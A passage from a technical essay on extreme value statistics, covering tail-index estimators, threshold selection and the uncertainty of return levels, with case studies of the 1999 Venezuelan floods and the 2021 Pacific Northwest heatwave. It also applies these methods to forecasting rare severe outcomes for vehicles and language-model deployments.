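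Pickands' estimator, also from 1975, uses gaps instead of ratios. Van Dantzig's halving height, the rise that makes a high tide half as frequent, is a good way to understand it. It is constant in an exponential tail. More generally, each halving height in a generalized Pareto tail is $2^{\xi}$ times the one below it, so the steps grow if the tail is heavy and shrink if it has an upper limit. The analyst ranks the values from the largest, $x_{(1)}$, downwards and compares two successive steps:

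$$\hat\xi_{\text{Pickands}}=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{x_{(j)}-x_{(2j)}}{x_{(2j)}-x_{(4j)}}.$$

With $j=1$, the upper step is $100-80=20$ and the lower step is $80-50=30$, so the estimate of $\xi$ is −0.58. The estimator works for any $\xi$, and Dekkers and de Haan (1989), in *On the estimation of the extreme-value index and large quantile estimation*, gave conditions under which its errors approach a normal distribution. However, the estimator uses only three of the ranked values.

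The moment estimator keeps all the exceedances. Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan (1989), in *A moment estimator for the index of an extreme-value distribution*, extended Hill's method to every $\xi$ by adding the average of the squared logarithms. If $M_1$ is Hill's average and $M_2$ is the average of the squares, then

$$\hat\xi_{\text{moment}}=M_1+1-\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{M_1^2}{M_2}\right)^{-1}.$$

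In a Pareto tail, $M_2$ is twice $M_1^2$, so the last two terms cancel and leave Hill's estimate. In a lighter tail, $M_2$ is less than twice $M_1^2$, and the sum of the two terms is negative. For the five storms, $M_1=0.47$ and $M_2=0.31$, so the estimate is −0.30.

Hydrologists often use probability-weighted moments. These are averages of the excesses $y_i=x_i-u$, which here are 60, 40, 20, 10 and 5. The plain average is $\alpha_0=27$. For $\alpha_1$, the analyst first multiplies each excess by the share of the other excesses that are larger, so the weights are 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 and the average is 6.5. In a generalized Pareto distribution $\alpha_0=\sigma/(1-\xi)$ and $\alpha_1=\sigma/[2(2-\xi)]$. Solving the two equations gives

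$$\hat\xi=2-\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_0-2\alpha_1},\qquad \hat\sigma=\frac{2\alpha_0\alpha_1}{\alpha_0-2\alpha_1},$$

or $\hat\xi=0.07$ and $\hat\sigma=25$ mm/h for the five storms. According to Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, this estimator is consistent for $\xi<1$, and its errors approach a normal distribution for $\xi<1/2$.

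Maximum likelihood looks for the $\xi$ and $\sigma$ that make the observed excesses most probable. For $\xi\neq0$ they satisfy two equations that a computer solves numerically:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\left(1+\frac{\xi y_i}{\sigma}\right)=\xi,\qquad \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1+\xi y_i/\sigma}=\frac{1}{1+\xi}.$$

Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, proved that for $\xi>-1/2$ the errors approach a normal distribution with standard error $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$. The estimate of $\xi$ does not depend on the units or the starting point of the scale. For $\xi<-1$, the likelihood grows without limit as the upper limit of the fitted curve approaches the largest observation, so no maximum exists. In a tiny sample, the search can head towards such values of $\xi$ whatever the true tail. With the five storms, the likelihood keeps rising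 as the upper limit comes down towards 100 mm/h, so the method gives no estimate. Asai notes that the numerical search can also fail to converge when exceedances are few or $\xi$ is negative.

| Estimator | Consistent for | Standard error with $k$ exceedances | Five storms | After subtracting 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | $\xi>0$ | $\xi/\sqrt{k}$ | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Pickands | any $\xi$ | about $3.6/\sqrt{k}$ at $\xi=0$ | −0.58 | −0.58 |
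| Moment | any $\xi$ | $\sqrt{1+\xi^2}/\sqrt{k}$ for $\xi\ge0$ | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Probability-weighted moments | $\xi<1$ | about $1.15/\sqrt{k}$ at $\xi=0$ | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Maximum likelihood | $\xi>-1$ | $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$ for $\xi>-1/2$ | none | none |

Hill's estimator has the smallest standard error, but only because it assumes that the tail is heavy and that the measurement scale has a meaningful zero. When there isn't good reason to make both assumptions, maximum likelihood is the usual choice. It allows either sign of $\xi$ and extends easily to models in which the conditions change over time.

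### How many exceedances are enough

Ten years of the illustrative rainfall record contain 40 exceedances. If maximum likelihood gives $\hat\xi=0.1$, the standard error is $1.1/\sqrt{40}\approx0.17$ and the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.44, so we can't tell from these data whether the tail has an upper limit. At the lower end of the interval, with $\sigma$ still at 12, rainfall could never exceed 80 mm/h. At the upper end, it would have no limit, and the tail would be far heavier than in the example.

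If the estimated shape parameter were 0.1, the maker would need about 465 exceedances for the confidence interval to exclude zero. Collecting them would take about 116 years at four storms a year. Far more data are available for language models. The top 0.1% of a million queries contains 1,000 exceedances, which reduces the standard error to about 0.035.

The standard error measures only sampling error. It assumes that the exceedances are independent and that the generalized Pareto distribution fits them exactly. The 250,000 km driving test shows that the error it leaves out can be large. For the Brake Threat Number, the formula gives a 95% interval for $\xi$ of about −0.22 to 0.05 at Åsljung and Fredriksson's highest threshold, and about 0.07 to 0.13 at their lowest. The intervals do not overlap, although they come from the same driving data, so at least one threshold gave a misleading fit.

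### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold adds exceedances and reduces the standard error, but the additional observations are less extreme and may not follow the generalized Pareto distribution, which would bias the estimate. Raising the threshold reduces this bias but leaves less data. The standard error is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of exceedances, so keeping a quarter of them doubles the standard error.

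A fixed percentage is a poor rule for choosing $k$ in very large datasets. The estimate converges only if $k$ grows with the size of the dataset $n$ while the share $k/n$ shrinks towards zero, which is why Belzile and Davison reject fixed shares. A top-5% rule keeps 50 observations out of a thousand, which is a small sample, and 50,000 out of a million, many of which are probably not extreme.

The traditional method is to look at a graph. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above $u$, then it also holds above any higher threshold $v$, with the same $\xi$ and a scale of $\sigma+\xi(v-u)$. The average amount by which observations above $v$ exceed it is then

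$$e(v)=\frac{\sigma+\xi(v-u)}{1-\xi},$$

which is a straight line in $v$ with slope $\xi/(1-\xi)$. On a mean-excess plot the analyst draws the observed averages against $v$ and looks for the point above which they form a straight line. A rising line indicates a heavy tail, a flat one an exponential tail and a falling one an upper limit.

In the illustrative rainfall record with $\xi=0.1$, the mean excess rises from 13.3 mm/h at a threshold of 30 mm/h to 16.7 mm/h at 60 mm/h. With $\xi=0$ it would stay at 12 mm/h. But twenty years of data would contain only about nine storms above 60 mm/h, and the average of nine such excesses has a standard error of about 6 mm/h. The plot is therefore least reliable at high thresholds, where it matters most.

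A parameter stability plot shows estimates of $\xi$ at a series of increasing thresholds, with confidence intervals. The analyst chooses the lowest threshold above which the estimates stay roughly constant. Neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so a run of similar values is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Flood peaks on the River Nidd in England are the standard hard case. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) shows that the 154 peaks recorded between 1934 and 1969 give estimates of $\xi$ near 0.5 at low thresholds and near −0.5 at high ones.

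### Automatic selection and its uncertainty

Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold and find that none is clearly best. In their simulations, many of the automatic procedures returned the lowest threshold available. They also tested an "oracle" procedure that used the true answer to choose the threshold. With 2,000 observations, it usually kept the top 10 to 13%, more than Asai's typical 5%. Belzile and Davison doubt that a "correct threshold" exists, because the transition from ordinary to extreme values is gradual in most datasets.

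They also applied the procedures to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova in Italy, recorded between 1878 and 2016. Fourteen procedures, nearly all using maximum likelihood, gave thresholds from 14 mm a day, which left 663 exceedances, to 53 mm a day, which left 34. Their estimates of $\xi$ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but their 100-year levels were all between 108 and 125 mm. The procedures that used Hill's estimator gave 100-year levels from 107 to 348 mm.

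The fourteen fits agree closely on the 100-year level, even though $\xi$ matters most, for two reasons. First, a high $\xi$ tends to come with a low $\sigma$ in a real fit, and the two partly offset each other, whereas the rainfall example held $\sigma$ fixed while $\xi$ changed. Second, the Padova record is 139 years long, so estimating its 100-year level requires almost no extrapolation. The agreement disappears farther out. Two of the fits, with $\xi=0.08$ and $\xi=0.24$, give 100-year levels of 110 and 125 mm but 10,000-year levels of about 220 and 400 mm. A developer who forecasts from thousands of test queries to billions in deployment is extrapolating far beyond the data, as in the 10,000-year case.

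Murphy and colleagues' automatic method for choosing the threshold was among the methods that did well in Belzile and Davison's comparison. For each candidate threshold, it resamples the exceedances 100 times with replacement and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to each resample. It then measures the average gap between the quantiles of the fitted curve and those of the resample, and selects the threshold with the smallest average gap. The gaps are large when the threshold is too low, because the curve has the wrong shape, and when it is too high, because a curve fitted to a handful of points varies a lot between resamples.

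For the River Nidd, this method chose a threshold of 67 m³/s, close to the bottom of the data, and estimated $\xi$ at 0.26 with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.46. An older automatic method chose 149 m³/s and estimated $\xi$ at −0.15, with an interval of −1.00 to 0.70. With a different list of candidate thresholds, the older method chose 65 m³/s.

Analysts usually select a threshold and then calculate their intervals as if they had known it in advance. Murphy and colleagues instead resample the whole dataset 200 times and choose a new threshold each time. They then simulate 200 samples from each fit, which gives 40,000 estimates whose spread includes the uncertainty about the threshold. They tested this on simulated datasets of 1,000 values, for which they knew the level that one value in 100,000 exceeds. The usual 95% intervals contained that level 79% of the time, while the new ones, which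 were 62% wider on average, contained it 94% of the time.

Another approach is to model the whole dataset, with one distribution below the threshold and a generalized Pareto distribution above it, and to estimate the threshold along with the other parameters. The threshold then doesn't have to be chosen separately, but a poor model of the values below it can distort the estimate of the tail. Other models add a parameter to the generalized Pareto distribution for the region near the threshold, which allows a lower threshold. Belzile and Davison warn that this parameter is hard to separate from $\xi$, and they are not sure that the lower threshold justifies the added uncertainty.

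### How slowly the limit arrives

Even an ideal threshold leaves some bias, because the generalized Pareto distribution is a limit that real data may approach very slowly. The normal distribution is the classic example. Its tail index is zero in the limit, but at any finite threshold $v$ its tail has a local index of

$$\xi(v)=v\,\frac{1-\Phi(v)}{\varphi(v)}-1,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below $v$. This is −0.27 at the level that 10% of values exceed and −0.13 at the level that 1% exceed. At six standard deviations, which about one value in a billion exceeds, it is still −0.026.

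A fit uses the whole tail above the threshold, so its shape estimate is closer to zero than the local index. Belzile and Davison fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to ten million normal exceedances at each of three thresholds. The shape estimates were −0.123 for the top 10% of values, −0.117 for the top 5% and −0.088 for the top 1%. In principle the estimates must approach zero as the sample grows, but the normal tail is so short that they are still clearly negative with ten million exceedances.

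Despite this bias, the fitted curves matched the true quantiles closely down to about one exceedance in 10,000. Farther out they fail, because a negative $\xi$ implies an upper limit that the normal distribution does not have. For the fit to the top 5%, that limit is about 5.6 standard deviations, which normal values exceed about once in 100 million. If a severity variable were normal, a deployment of ten billion queries would contain about a hundred values above the forecast's upper limit.

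For the lognormal distribution, the error goes in the other direction. The limit of $\xi$ is also zero, but fits to the top 20% of values give $\xi=0.28$. At that threshold, using the true limit of zero gives half the true value for the level that one value in a thousand exceeds, while the fitted 0.28 gives a level within 3% of the true one. A method that fixes $\xi$ at zero in advance, as the straight-line fits of Jones and colleagues to language-model risk scores do, risks the same kind of underestimate. The best $\xi$ for a forecast often differs from the true limit and depends on how far the forecast reaches. Far enough out, the fitted 0.28 must overestimate, because a lognormal tail eventually thins out faster than any tail with a positive index.

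Accounting for uncertainty in the threshold only partly helps. When Murphy and colleagues drew samples of 2,000 values from a normal distribution and estimated the level that one value in 200,000 exceeds, the usual 95% intervals contained the true level 51% of the time. Including the threshold uncertainty raised this to 76%. Murphy and colleagues suspect that no threshold is high enough to remove the bias in samples of realistic size.

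### Block maxima or exceedances

Bücher and Zhou find that neither exceedances nor block maxima, the highest values in each year or other period, are better in general. Many researchers consider block maxima wasteful because they use less of the data. For example, twenty years of the illustrative rainfall give 20 yearly maxima but 80 exceedances. However, the better method also depends on which limit the data approach faster. Exceedances suit an exact Pareto distribution, because they already follow their limit. Block maxima suit the Fréchet distribution, the heavy-tailed form of the generalized extreme value distribution, because its maxima already follow theirs. For the normal distribution, convergence is extremely slow with either method.

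When the block maxima and exceedance methods converge at the same rate and use the same number $k$ of blocks or exceedances, block maxima give a smaller variance but a larger bias. Bücher and Zhou compare four combinations of method and estimator. When each method uses its own best $k$, maximum likelihood applied to exceedances has the smallest overall error of the four.

The choice between exceedances and block maxima also depends on the question the developer wants to answer. Exceedances directly give the severity that one query in a million exceeds, while block maxima directly give the severity that the worst query of the day exceeds once in a hundred days. Because extremes arrive in clusters, converting either answer into the other requires an estimate of the extremal index, and such estimates are often unreliable. Block maxima also need a block length. For floods the year is an obvious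 choice, but a system in service for 18 months has only one complete year of data, so its developer would have to use days or weeks and check that their maxima are extreme enough.

### Other sites and earlier experience

When one record is too short, an analyst can pool it with others. Suppose that ten weather stations share the same tail index, and that each has 40 exceedances from separate storms. Pooling them reduces the standard error at $\hat\xi=0.1$ from 0.17 to 0.055 and narrows the 95% interval to between about −0.01 and 0.21. In practice, one storm often hits several neighbouring stations, so the ten records contain less information than ten independent records would. If the stations have different tail indices, the pooled estimate may be wrong for all of them.

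A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling all the sites' data and treating each site alone. It assumes that the sites' parameters are separate draws from one common distribution, and it pulls the estimates for sites with little data towards the average. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used such a model for near-collisions at three intersections with traffic lights in Surrey, British Columbia. The model estimates the threshold along with its other parameters and lets it vary with the traffic in each cycle of the lights. Of the five distributions tried for the ordinary conflicts, the lognormal gave the best crash estimates, which were also better than those from thresholds chosen from graphs. Three intersections in one city give little information about how much sites differ, so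 the result is weak evidence that pooling would work elsewhere. Makers of automated vehicles could pool across cities in the same way, or across software versions if they had reason to think that the tails were similar.

Past experience with $\xi$ can also help estimate it. According to Belzile and Davison, reasonable values for most environmental quantities, including rainfall, wind speed and temperature, lie between −0.5 and 0.25. The forecast of 231 mm/h used $\xi=0.3$, which is outside this range, so it is unlikely even before anyone looks at the data. A Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a prior, which is a probability distribution for $\xi$, and then updates it with the data.

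With a short record, the prior has a large influence. Suppose the vehicle's maker uses a normal prior with a 95% range of −0.5 to 0.25 and combines it with the estimate of 0.1 from 40 exceedances. The combined estimate is almost exactly zero, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.25, about a quarter narrower than the interval from the exceedances alone. But if $\sigma$ stays at 12 mm/h, the prior alone lowers the illustrative 100-year level from 128 to 102 mm/h.

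Asai derives priors that an analyst can update with simple formulas instead of simulation. However, the analyst must first decide whether $\xi$ is positive, zero or negative, and 40 exceedances are too few to settle that. Decades of earlier studies can inform the decision for rainfall, but developers have no comparable estimates for conversation lengths or risk scores, so a narrow prior for those variables would be mostly guesswork.

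## How uncertain the forecast level is

The illustrative rainfall record gives a 100-year level of 128 mm/h. If the vehicle's maker has ten years of data, that figure comes from 40 storms, and a different ten years in the same climate would have given a different one. Analysts usually make a first estimate of this variation with the delta method, which assumes that small errors in the fitted parameters change the level proportionally. They can then convert the variances of the parameters into a variance for the level.

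For maximum likelihood with $k$ exceedances, the variances and covariance are

$$\text{Var}(\hat\sigma)=\frac{2\sigma^2(1+\xi)}{k},\qquad \text{Var}(\hat\xi)=\frac{(1+\xi)^2}{k},\qquad \text{Cov}(\hat\sigma,\hat\xi)=-\frac{\sigma(1+\xi)}{k}.$$

With 40 storms, $\sigma=12$ and $\xi=0.1$, the standard errors are 2.8 mm/h for $\sigma$ and 0.17 for $\xi$. The 100-year level rises by 8.2 mm/h for each extra 1 mm/h of $\sigma$, and by 3.2 mm/h for each extra 0.01 of $\xi$. Errors in $\sigma$ contribute 533 to the variance of the level, and errors in $\xi$ contribute 3,181. These errors tend to offset each other, which reduces the variance by 1,756, and the uncertain number of storms per year adds 12. The total variance is 1,970, so the standard error of the level is about 44 mm/h.

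A symmetric 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 42 to 214 mm/h. The lower end is far too low, because on the fitted curve about 15 of the 40 storms already in the record would have peaked above 42 mm/h, and the largest would typically have reached about 90 mm/h.

### Profile likelihood

The symmetric interval fails because raising $\xi$ changes the level more than lowering it by the same amount does. With $\sigma$ held at 12, lowering $\xi$ by one standard error reduces the 100-year level by 40 mm/h, to 88, while raising $\xi$ by one standard error increases the level by 84 mm/h. A realistic interval must therefore extend further above the estimate than below it.

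Profile likelihood produces one by testing each candidate level directly. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the 100-year level could be 300 mm/h. Many pairs of $\sigma$ and $\xi$ give that level, since for any chosen level $x$ and any $\xi$ the scale has to be

$$\sigma=\frac{\xi\,(x-u)}{(\lambda T)^{\xi}-1}.$$

The analyst tries different values of $\xi$ and keeps the pair of $\xi$ and $\sigma$ that makes the recorded storms most probable, here about $\xi=0.41$ and $\sigma=10.4$. If the 40 storms are spread out roughly as the original curve predicts, the log-likelihood at this pair is only a little more than 1 below its maximum. A 95% interval includes every level for which this drop is less than 1.92, so it includes 300 mm/h, which the delta method excluded by a wide margin.

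Repeating this for every candidate level gives an interval from roughly 85 to 500 mm/h. Its lower end is now close to the largest storms in the record.

Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, tested both kinds of interval on simulated records of 20 summers. They forecast the highest value in 100 summers from the largest 20 to 60 observations in each record. The true value should have exceeded the symmetric interval's upper limit 5% of the time, but it did so about 30% of the time. Calculating the interval on a logarithmic scale reduced this only to between 20% and 30%. Belzile and Davison conclude that nobody should use such intervals for these forecasts.

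Profile intervals did much better, but they still tended to lie too low, and the true level could exceed their upper limits more than twice as often as intended. Adjusting the likelihood for small samples usually helped. This widened the intervals by about 25% with 60 exceedances and nearly doubled their width with 20.

### The bootstrap and Bayesian prediction

The bootstrap replaces these formulas with simulation. In a parametric bootstrap, the analyst draws 40 artificial storms from the fitted distribution, fits a new distribution to them, calculates its 100-year level and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval doesn't have to be symmetric, and it can account for uncertainty from steps that formulas leave out, such as the choice of threshold in the double resampling of Murphy and colleagues.

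Drawing from the recorded storms with replacement avoids relying on the fitted curve, but no resample can contain a storm larger than the largest on record. Drawing from the curve and drawing from the record also both carry over any bias in the original fit, because they use the curve or the record in place of the true distribution.

A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior, the prior updated with the data, which gives each combination of parameters a probability. The analyst can then forecast the largest storm $M$ of a year, or of the vehicle's whole life, by averaging over all the combinations:

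$$P(M\le x \mid \text{data})=\int P(M\le x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid \text{data})\,d\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for $\lambda$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$. This is the predictive distribution. It usually gives more probability to very severe events than the single best fit does.

To see why, suppose that $\xi$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, with the other illustrative inputs unchanged. The yearly chance of rain above 128 mm/h is 0.11% if $\xi$ is 0 and 3.1% if it is 0.2. The average is 1.6%, or once in 62 years, compared with once in 100 years when $\xi$ is fixed at the midpoint of 0.1. To keep the yearly chance at 1%, the limit would have to rise to about 144 mm/h.

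These methods serve different purposes for a maker who must choose one test limit. A profile interval gives the range of 100-year levels compatible with the record, so its upper end suits a maker who wants some confidence that the true level is no higher. The bootstrap estimates how much the answer would change if the maker repeated the whole procedure on another ten years of weather, which helps the maker decide whether to trust the procedure at all. The predictive distribution comes closest to what the maker needs. It gives a design-life level, which is a single severity with a stated chance of being exceeded during the vehicle's life, and it accounts for uncertainty about the parameters.

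### How the interval widens with distance

The standard error grows faster than the level as the forecast extends further beyond the record. The delta method is good enough to show this, even though its confidence intervals are poor. The table uses the illustrative rainfall parameters.

| Return period | Estimated level | Standard error, 10 years of data | Standard error, 100 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
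| 10 years | 84 mm/h | 14 mm/h | 4 mm/h |
| 100 years | 128 mm/h | 44 mm/h | 14 mm/h |
| 1,000 years | 185 mm/h | 106 mm/h | 34 mm/h |

With ten years of data, the standard error is 16% of the 10-year level and 57% of the 1,000-year level. Ten times as much data reduces each standard error by a factor of about three.

Fixing $\xi$ at zero instead of estimating it gives a much narrower interval. With the same data, it reduces the standard error of the illustrative 100-year level from 44 to about 12 mm/h. *General extreme value modeling and application of bootstrap on rainfall data* (2014) fixes $\xi$ at zero for an Australian rainfall record and reports a 100-year level of 176 mm, with an interval of 163 to 188 mm. That interval is wider than the one for the 4-year level, which runs from 100 to 110 mm, but it still leaves out uncertainty about $\xi$, the main source of uncertainty in the forecast.

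### Venezuela, December 1999

In mid-December 1999, the airport at Maiquetía on the Venezuelan coast recorded 120, 410 and 290 mm of rain on three successive days. According to *Dragon-kings* (2012), the largest daily total since 1961 had been 140 mm. The rain set off landslides and floods that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

Earlier analysts had fitted a Gumbel distribution, which is the generalized extreme value distribution with $\xi=0$, to the yearly maxima. Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, note that none of the standard checks had indicated a bad fit. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, reanalysed the pre-disaster rainfall to see whether a better method would have given warning. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005) extended that work in *A case for a reassessment of the risks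 of extreme hydrological hazards*. All the return periods below are for a day with 410 mm of rain, estimated without the 1999 event.

| Data and model | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly maxima, $\xi$ fixed at 0 | 17.6 million years | 2.17 million years |
| Yearly maxima, $\xi$ estimated | 4,280 years | 660 years |
| Daily rainfall, no seasons | not given | 260 years |
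| Daily rainfall, two seasons | not given | 130 years |

Estimating $\xi$ instead of fixing it made the largest difference, dividing the maximum likelihood estimate of the return period by about 4,000. Averaging over the parameters, with the same data and family of distributions, divided it by another 6.5. Using daily records and dividing the year into seasons brought the return period down to 130 years, which means a chance of about one in three of at least one such day in 50 years. Coles, Pericchi and Sisson (2003) describe the event as "extreme, but not implausible" in *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling*.

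Sisson and colleagues found the same pattern in Nicaragua, where Hurricane Mitch brought about twice as much water into Lake Managua in 1998 as any earlier storm on record. The Gumbel fit gave a return period of 824,000 years for the storm. Estimating $\xi$ reduced it to 916 years, and Bayesian prediction reduced it to 311 years.

Both cases are weakened by hindsight, because the researchers knew which events their models had to make plausible, and nearly every change they made had that effect. Sisson and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred method will generally give higher levels than the alternatives, and that designers cannot always afford to build for them. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, with 35 years of data, the method gave a 1,000-year level of 1,404 mm of rain in a day, which they accept may be physically unrealistic. Engineers who know a firm physical maximum can cut the distribution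 off there, but Sisson and colleagues advise against guessing one.

Adding the disaster to the data doesn't solve the problem either. It reduces the estimated return period from 130 to 70 years in the two-season model, but the analysts had stopped collecting data just after the largest event ever seen there. Belzile and Davison point out that ignoring this makes the estimated risk too high.

### The heatwave of June 2021

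In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke temperature records by several degrees. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, the highest temperature ever recorded in Canada. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) give estimates of 619 heat-related deaths in British Columbia and nearly 300 in Washington and Oregon.

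Distributions fitted to earlier summers had a negative $\xi$, and therefore an upper limit. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) reports that in two previous studies this limit was below the hottest temperatures of 2021, even after the analysts had allowed for climate change, so the fitted models gave those temperatures a probability of zero.

An estimated upper limit is sensitive to small changes in $\xi$, because its formula divides by $\xi$. In the illustrative rainfall example, moving $\xi$ from −0.1 to −0.05 raises the limit from 150 to 270 mm/h, and a sample of 40 storms is too small to tell those two values apart. An observation above the best estimate of the limit is therefore weaker evidence against a model than it seems, but it does show that nobody should use that estimate as the most severe condition a system can meet.

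Short records can make the problem worse. In simulations by Belzile and Davison, fits to 60 or fewer exceedances tended to underestimate $\xi$ and overestimate the scale. The second error only partly offset the first, so forecasts far into the tail were too low even when the model was correct. This bias is probably not the whole explanation for the heatwave. The studies of 2021 used yearly maxima, for which Belzile and Davison found profile intervals reliable even with 20 observations, and many of the weather stations had decades of data.

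Philip and colleagues dealt with the zero probability by assuming that the heatwave came from the same distribution as earlier ones and including it in the fit. This gave a return period of about 1,000 years in the current climate, which they call a first-order estimate. Zhang and colleagues cite two results that cast doubt on the assumption. At many stations, the distribution fit acceptably until the 2021 temperature was added. In a large set of climate simulations, comparably unusual temperatures occurred only about once in 100,000 years.

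The physical evidence is mixed. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes a heatwave that arose from much the same conditions as earlier ones, several of them at record strength. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a difference: condensation in a band of moist air over the Pacific had heated the air before it arrived. Weather forecasters, who model such processes directly, made good predictions of the temperatures several days ahead.

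Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the statistical forecast. They fitted one model to 438 stations, using only data from 1950 to 2020, and allowed for greenhouse gases, drought and the effect of one heatwave on many stations at once. The model's median estimates of the upper limits were above the observed 2021 temperatures at more than 96% of stations. This is a clear improvement on analysing each station alone, but it is a weak test, because a model can place its limit above a temperature and still give that temperature a probability near zero. Like the Venezuelan reanalyses, the model was built by people who knew what had happened.

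### Uncertainty about the model

All the intervals described so far assume that the model is right and only its parameters are uncertain. More data of the same kind reduces uncertainty about the parameters but may do little to reduce the error caused by a wrong model.

In the Venezuelan record for December to April, the season of the disaster, Süveges and Davison found two thresholds that passed their checks about equally well. With December 1999 left out, the lower threshold gave $\xi=0.27$ and a return period of about 600 years for 410 mm of rain, while the higher one gave $\xi=-0.03$ and a return period of 30 million years. Each estimate of $\xi$ had a standard error of 0.14. The higher threshold is preferable in theory, but only the fit at the lower one was compatible with the disaster.

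They suggest that the record mixes two kinds of storm. One is common, has a light tail, and supplies most of the values near the higher threshold. The other is rarer and usually brings less rain, but it has a heavy tail and occasionally produces a catastrophe. *Dragon-kings* describes a later analysis by the same researchers that sorted the rainfall into three types. It assigned the 1999 event to long wet spells, which have a heavy tail, and the other large events to local storms. More years of local storms would have made the estimate for those storms more precise without improving the estimate for long wet spells.

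Forecasts of the waves that offshore wind farms must withstand have both kinds of uncertainty. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* fits monthly instead of yearly maxima, separately for the output of each of eight climate models. Monthly maxima give twelve times as many observations and a much narrower interval for the 100-year wave height in the English Channel. For future scenarios, the wave heights forecast for a structure's lifetime still differ between climate models by up to 3 m in the Atlantic and the Channel and by about 10 m in the Mediterranean, and no single model's interval accounts for these differences.

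An analyst can average over several models as well as over parameters. Sisson and colleagues did this for Venezuela, using the data to estimate the number of seasons. Two seasons received a probability of 87% and three seasons 12%, and the return period hardly changed. But averaging covers only the models the analyst includes, and a developer who has never thought of a second kind of extreme event will not include a model that allows for one.

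A simpler check is to repeat the forecast with every defensible model and compare the results. Sisson and colleagues used four combinations of distribution and method for San Juan. Their estimates ranged from 208 to 307 mm a day for the 50-year rainfall and from 312 to 1,404 mm a day for the 1,000-year rainfall, so the highest was about 1.5 times the lowest at 50 years and 4.5 times at 1,000. The comparison doesn't give a confidence level, but it can show the return periods over which the models roughly agree.

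### Deciding with a wide interval

An interval of 85 to 500 mm/h for the 100-year level can still help a maker reject tests that are clearly too mild. A test that stops at 60 mm/h falls below the whole interval, so the maker can extend it without waiting for better data.

Estimates that differ widely can still support the same decision. In Venezuela, a return period of 660 years means a 7% chance of a day like the one in 1999 within 50 years, and a return period of 130 years means about 32%. With tens of thousands of lives at risk, either figure justifies better drainage and limits on building below the slopes. The Gumbel forecast of 17.6 million years put the chance at about 0.0003%, which would have justified doing nothing. Coles and Pericchi think designs based on their analysis might have reduced the damage.

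The width of the interval matters more when preparing for heavier rain is expensive. If the maker tests its cameras in simulation, going from 130 to 250 mm/h may cost little, and the maker can cover much of the interval without knowing where the true level lies. If every extra 10 mm/h requires a larger rain chamber or a redesigned sensor housing, choosing 500 mm/h over 130 is expensive, and ten years of data cannot show whether it is necessary. The maker would then do better to get longer records from nearby weather stations, or find out what kinds of storm the region can produce, before paying for the hardware.

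## Conditions that change, cluster or never appeared in the record

The interval of 85 to 500 mm/h for the illustrative 100-year level is valid only if the next ten years of rain follow the same distribution as the last ten. This assumption, called stationarity, fails if the climate changes or if the maker starts selling the vehicle in a wetter country. Statisticians usually respond by letting the parameters of the extreme value distribution vary. For yearly maxima, the simplest version gives the location parameter a linear trend, $\mu_t=\mu_0+\mu_1t$, where $t$ is the year. For exceedances, the number of storms per year $\lambda_t$ and the scale $\sigma_t$ can change in the same way. Most analysts keep $\xi$ constant, because a short record is barely enough to estimate one value.

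Parameters can also depend on a covariate, a measured circumstance such as the season or the speed of traffic. Cavadas, Lima Azevedo and colleagues (2018), in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, reanalysed the simulator experiment that produced nine head-on collisions. They let the location parameter depend on the speed of the car in front, the curvature of the road and other features of each manoeuvre. If the car in front drove 10 m/s faster, the typical time left before a collision fell by about a quarter of a second. For manoeuvres that left less than 1.5 seconds, their preferred model estimated a 1.95% chance of a collision, close to the observed share of 1.91%. With only nine collisions, however, any estimate between 0.7% and 3.1% would have been compatible with the data.

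A covariate model can give a forecast for roads with a different mix of speeds and curves if the maker knows the new mix. A trend model relies on the stronger assumption that the trend will continue.

### What "once in 100 years" means when the years differ

If conditions are stationary, the same level has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year, is expected to be exceeded once in the next 100 years, and takes 100 years on average to be exceeded. If conditions change over time, these three criteria give different levels.

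Applying the 1% chance to each year separately gives a new level every year. Rootzén and Katz describe a flood level whose return period is 100 years in the climate of 2015 but might fall to 90 years in the climate of 2065 and 70 in that of 2100. A yearly level is more useful for software, which a developer can update every year, than for a vehicle's cameras or for dikes, which engineers can't raise every year.

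Counting the exceedances expected over a future period gives a single level. *Seasonal trend assessment of US extreme precipitation via changepoint segmentation* (2025) defines its 25-year levels this way for 2025 to 2049. But such a level still has a 63% chance of being exceeded at least once, which Rootzén and Katz call unacceptable where an exceedance would be catastrophic.

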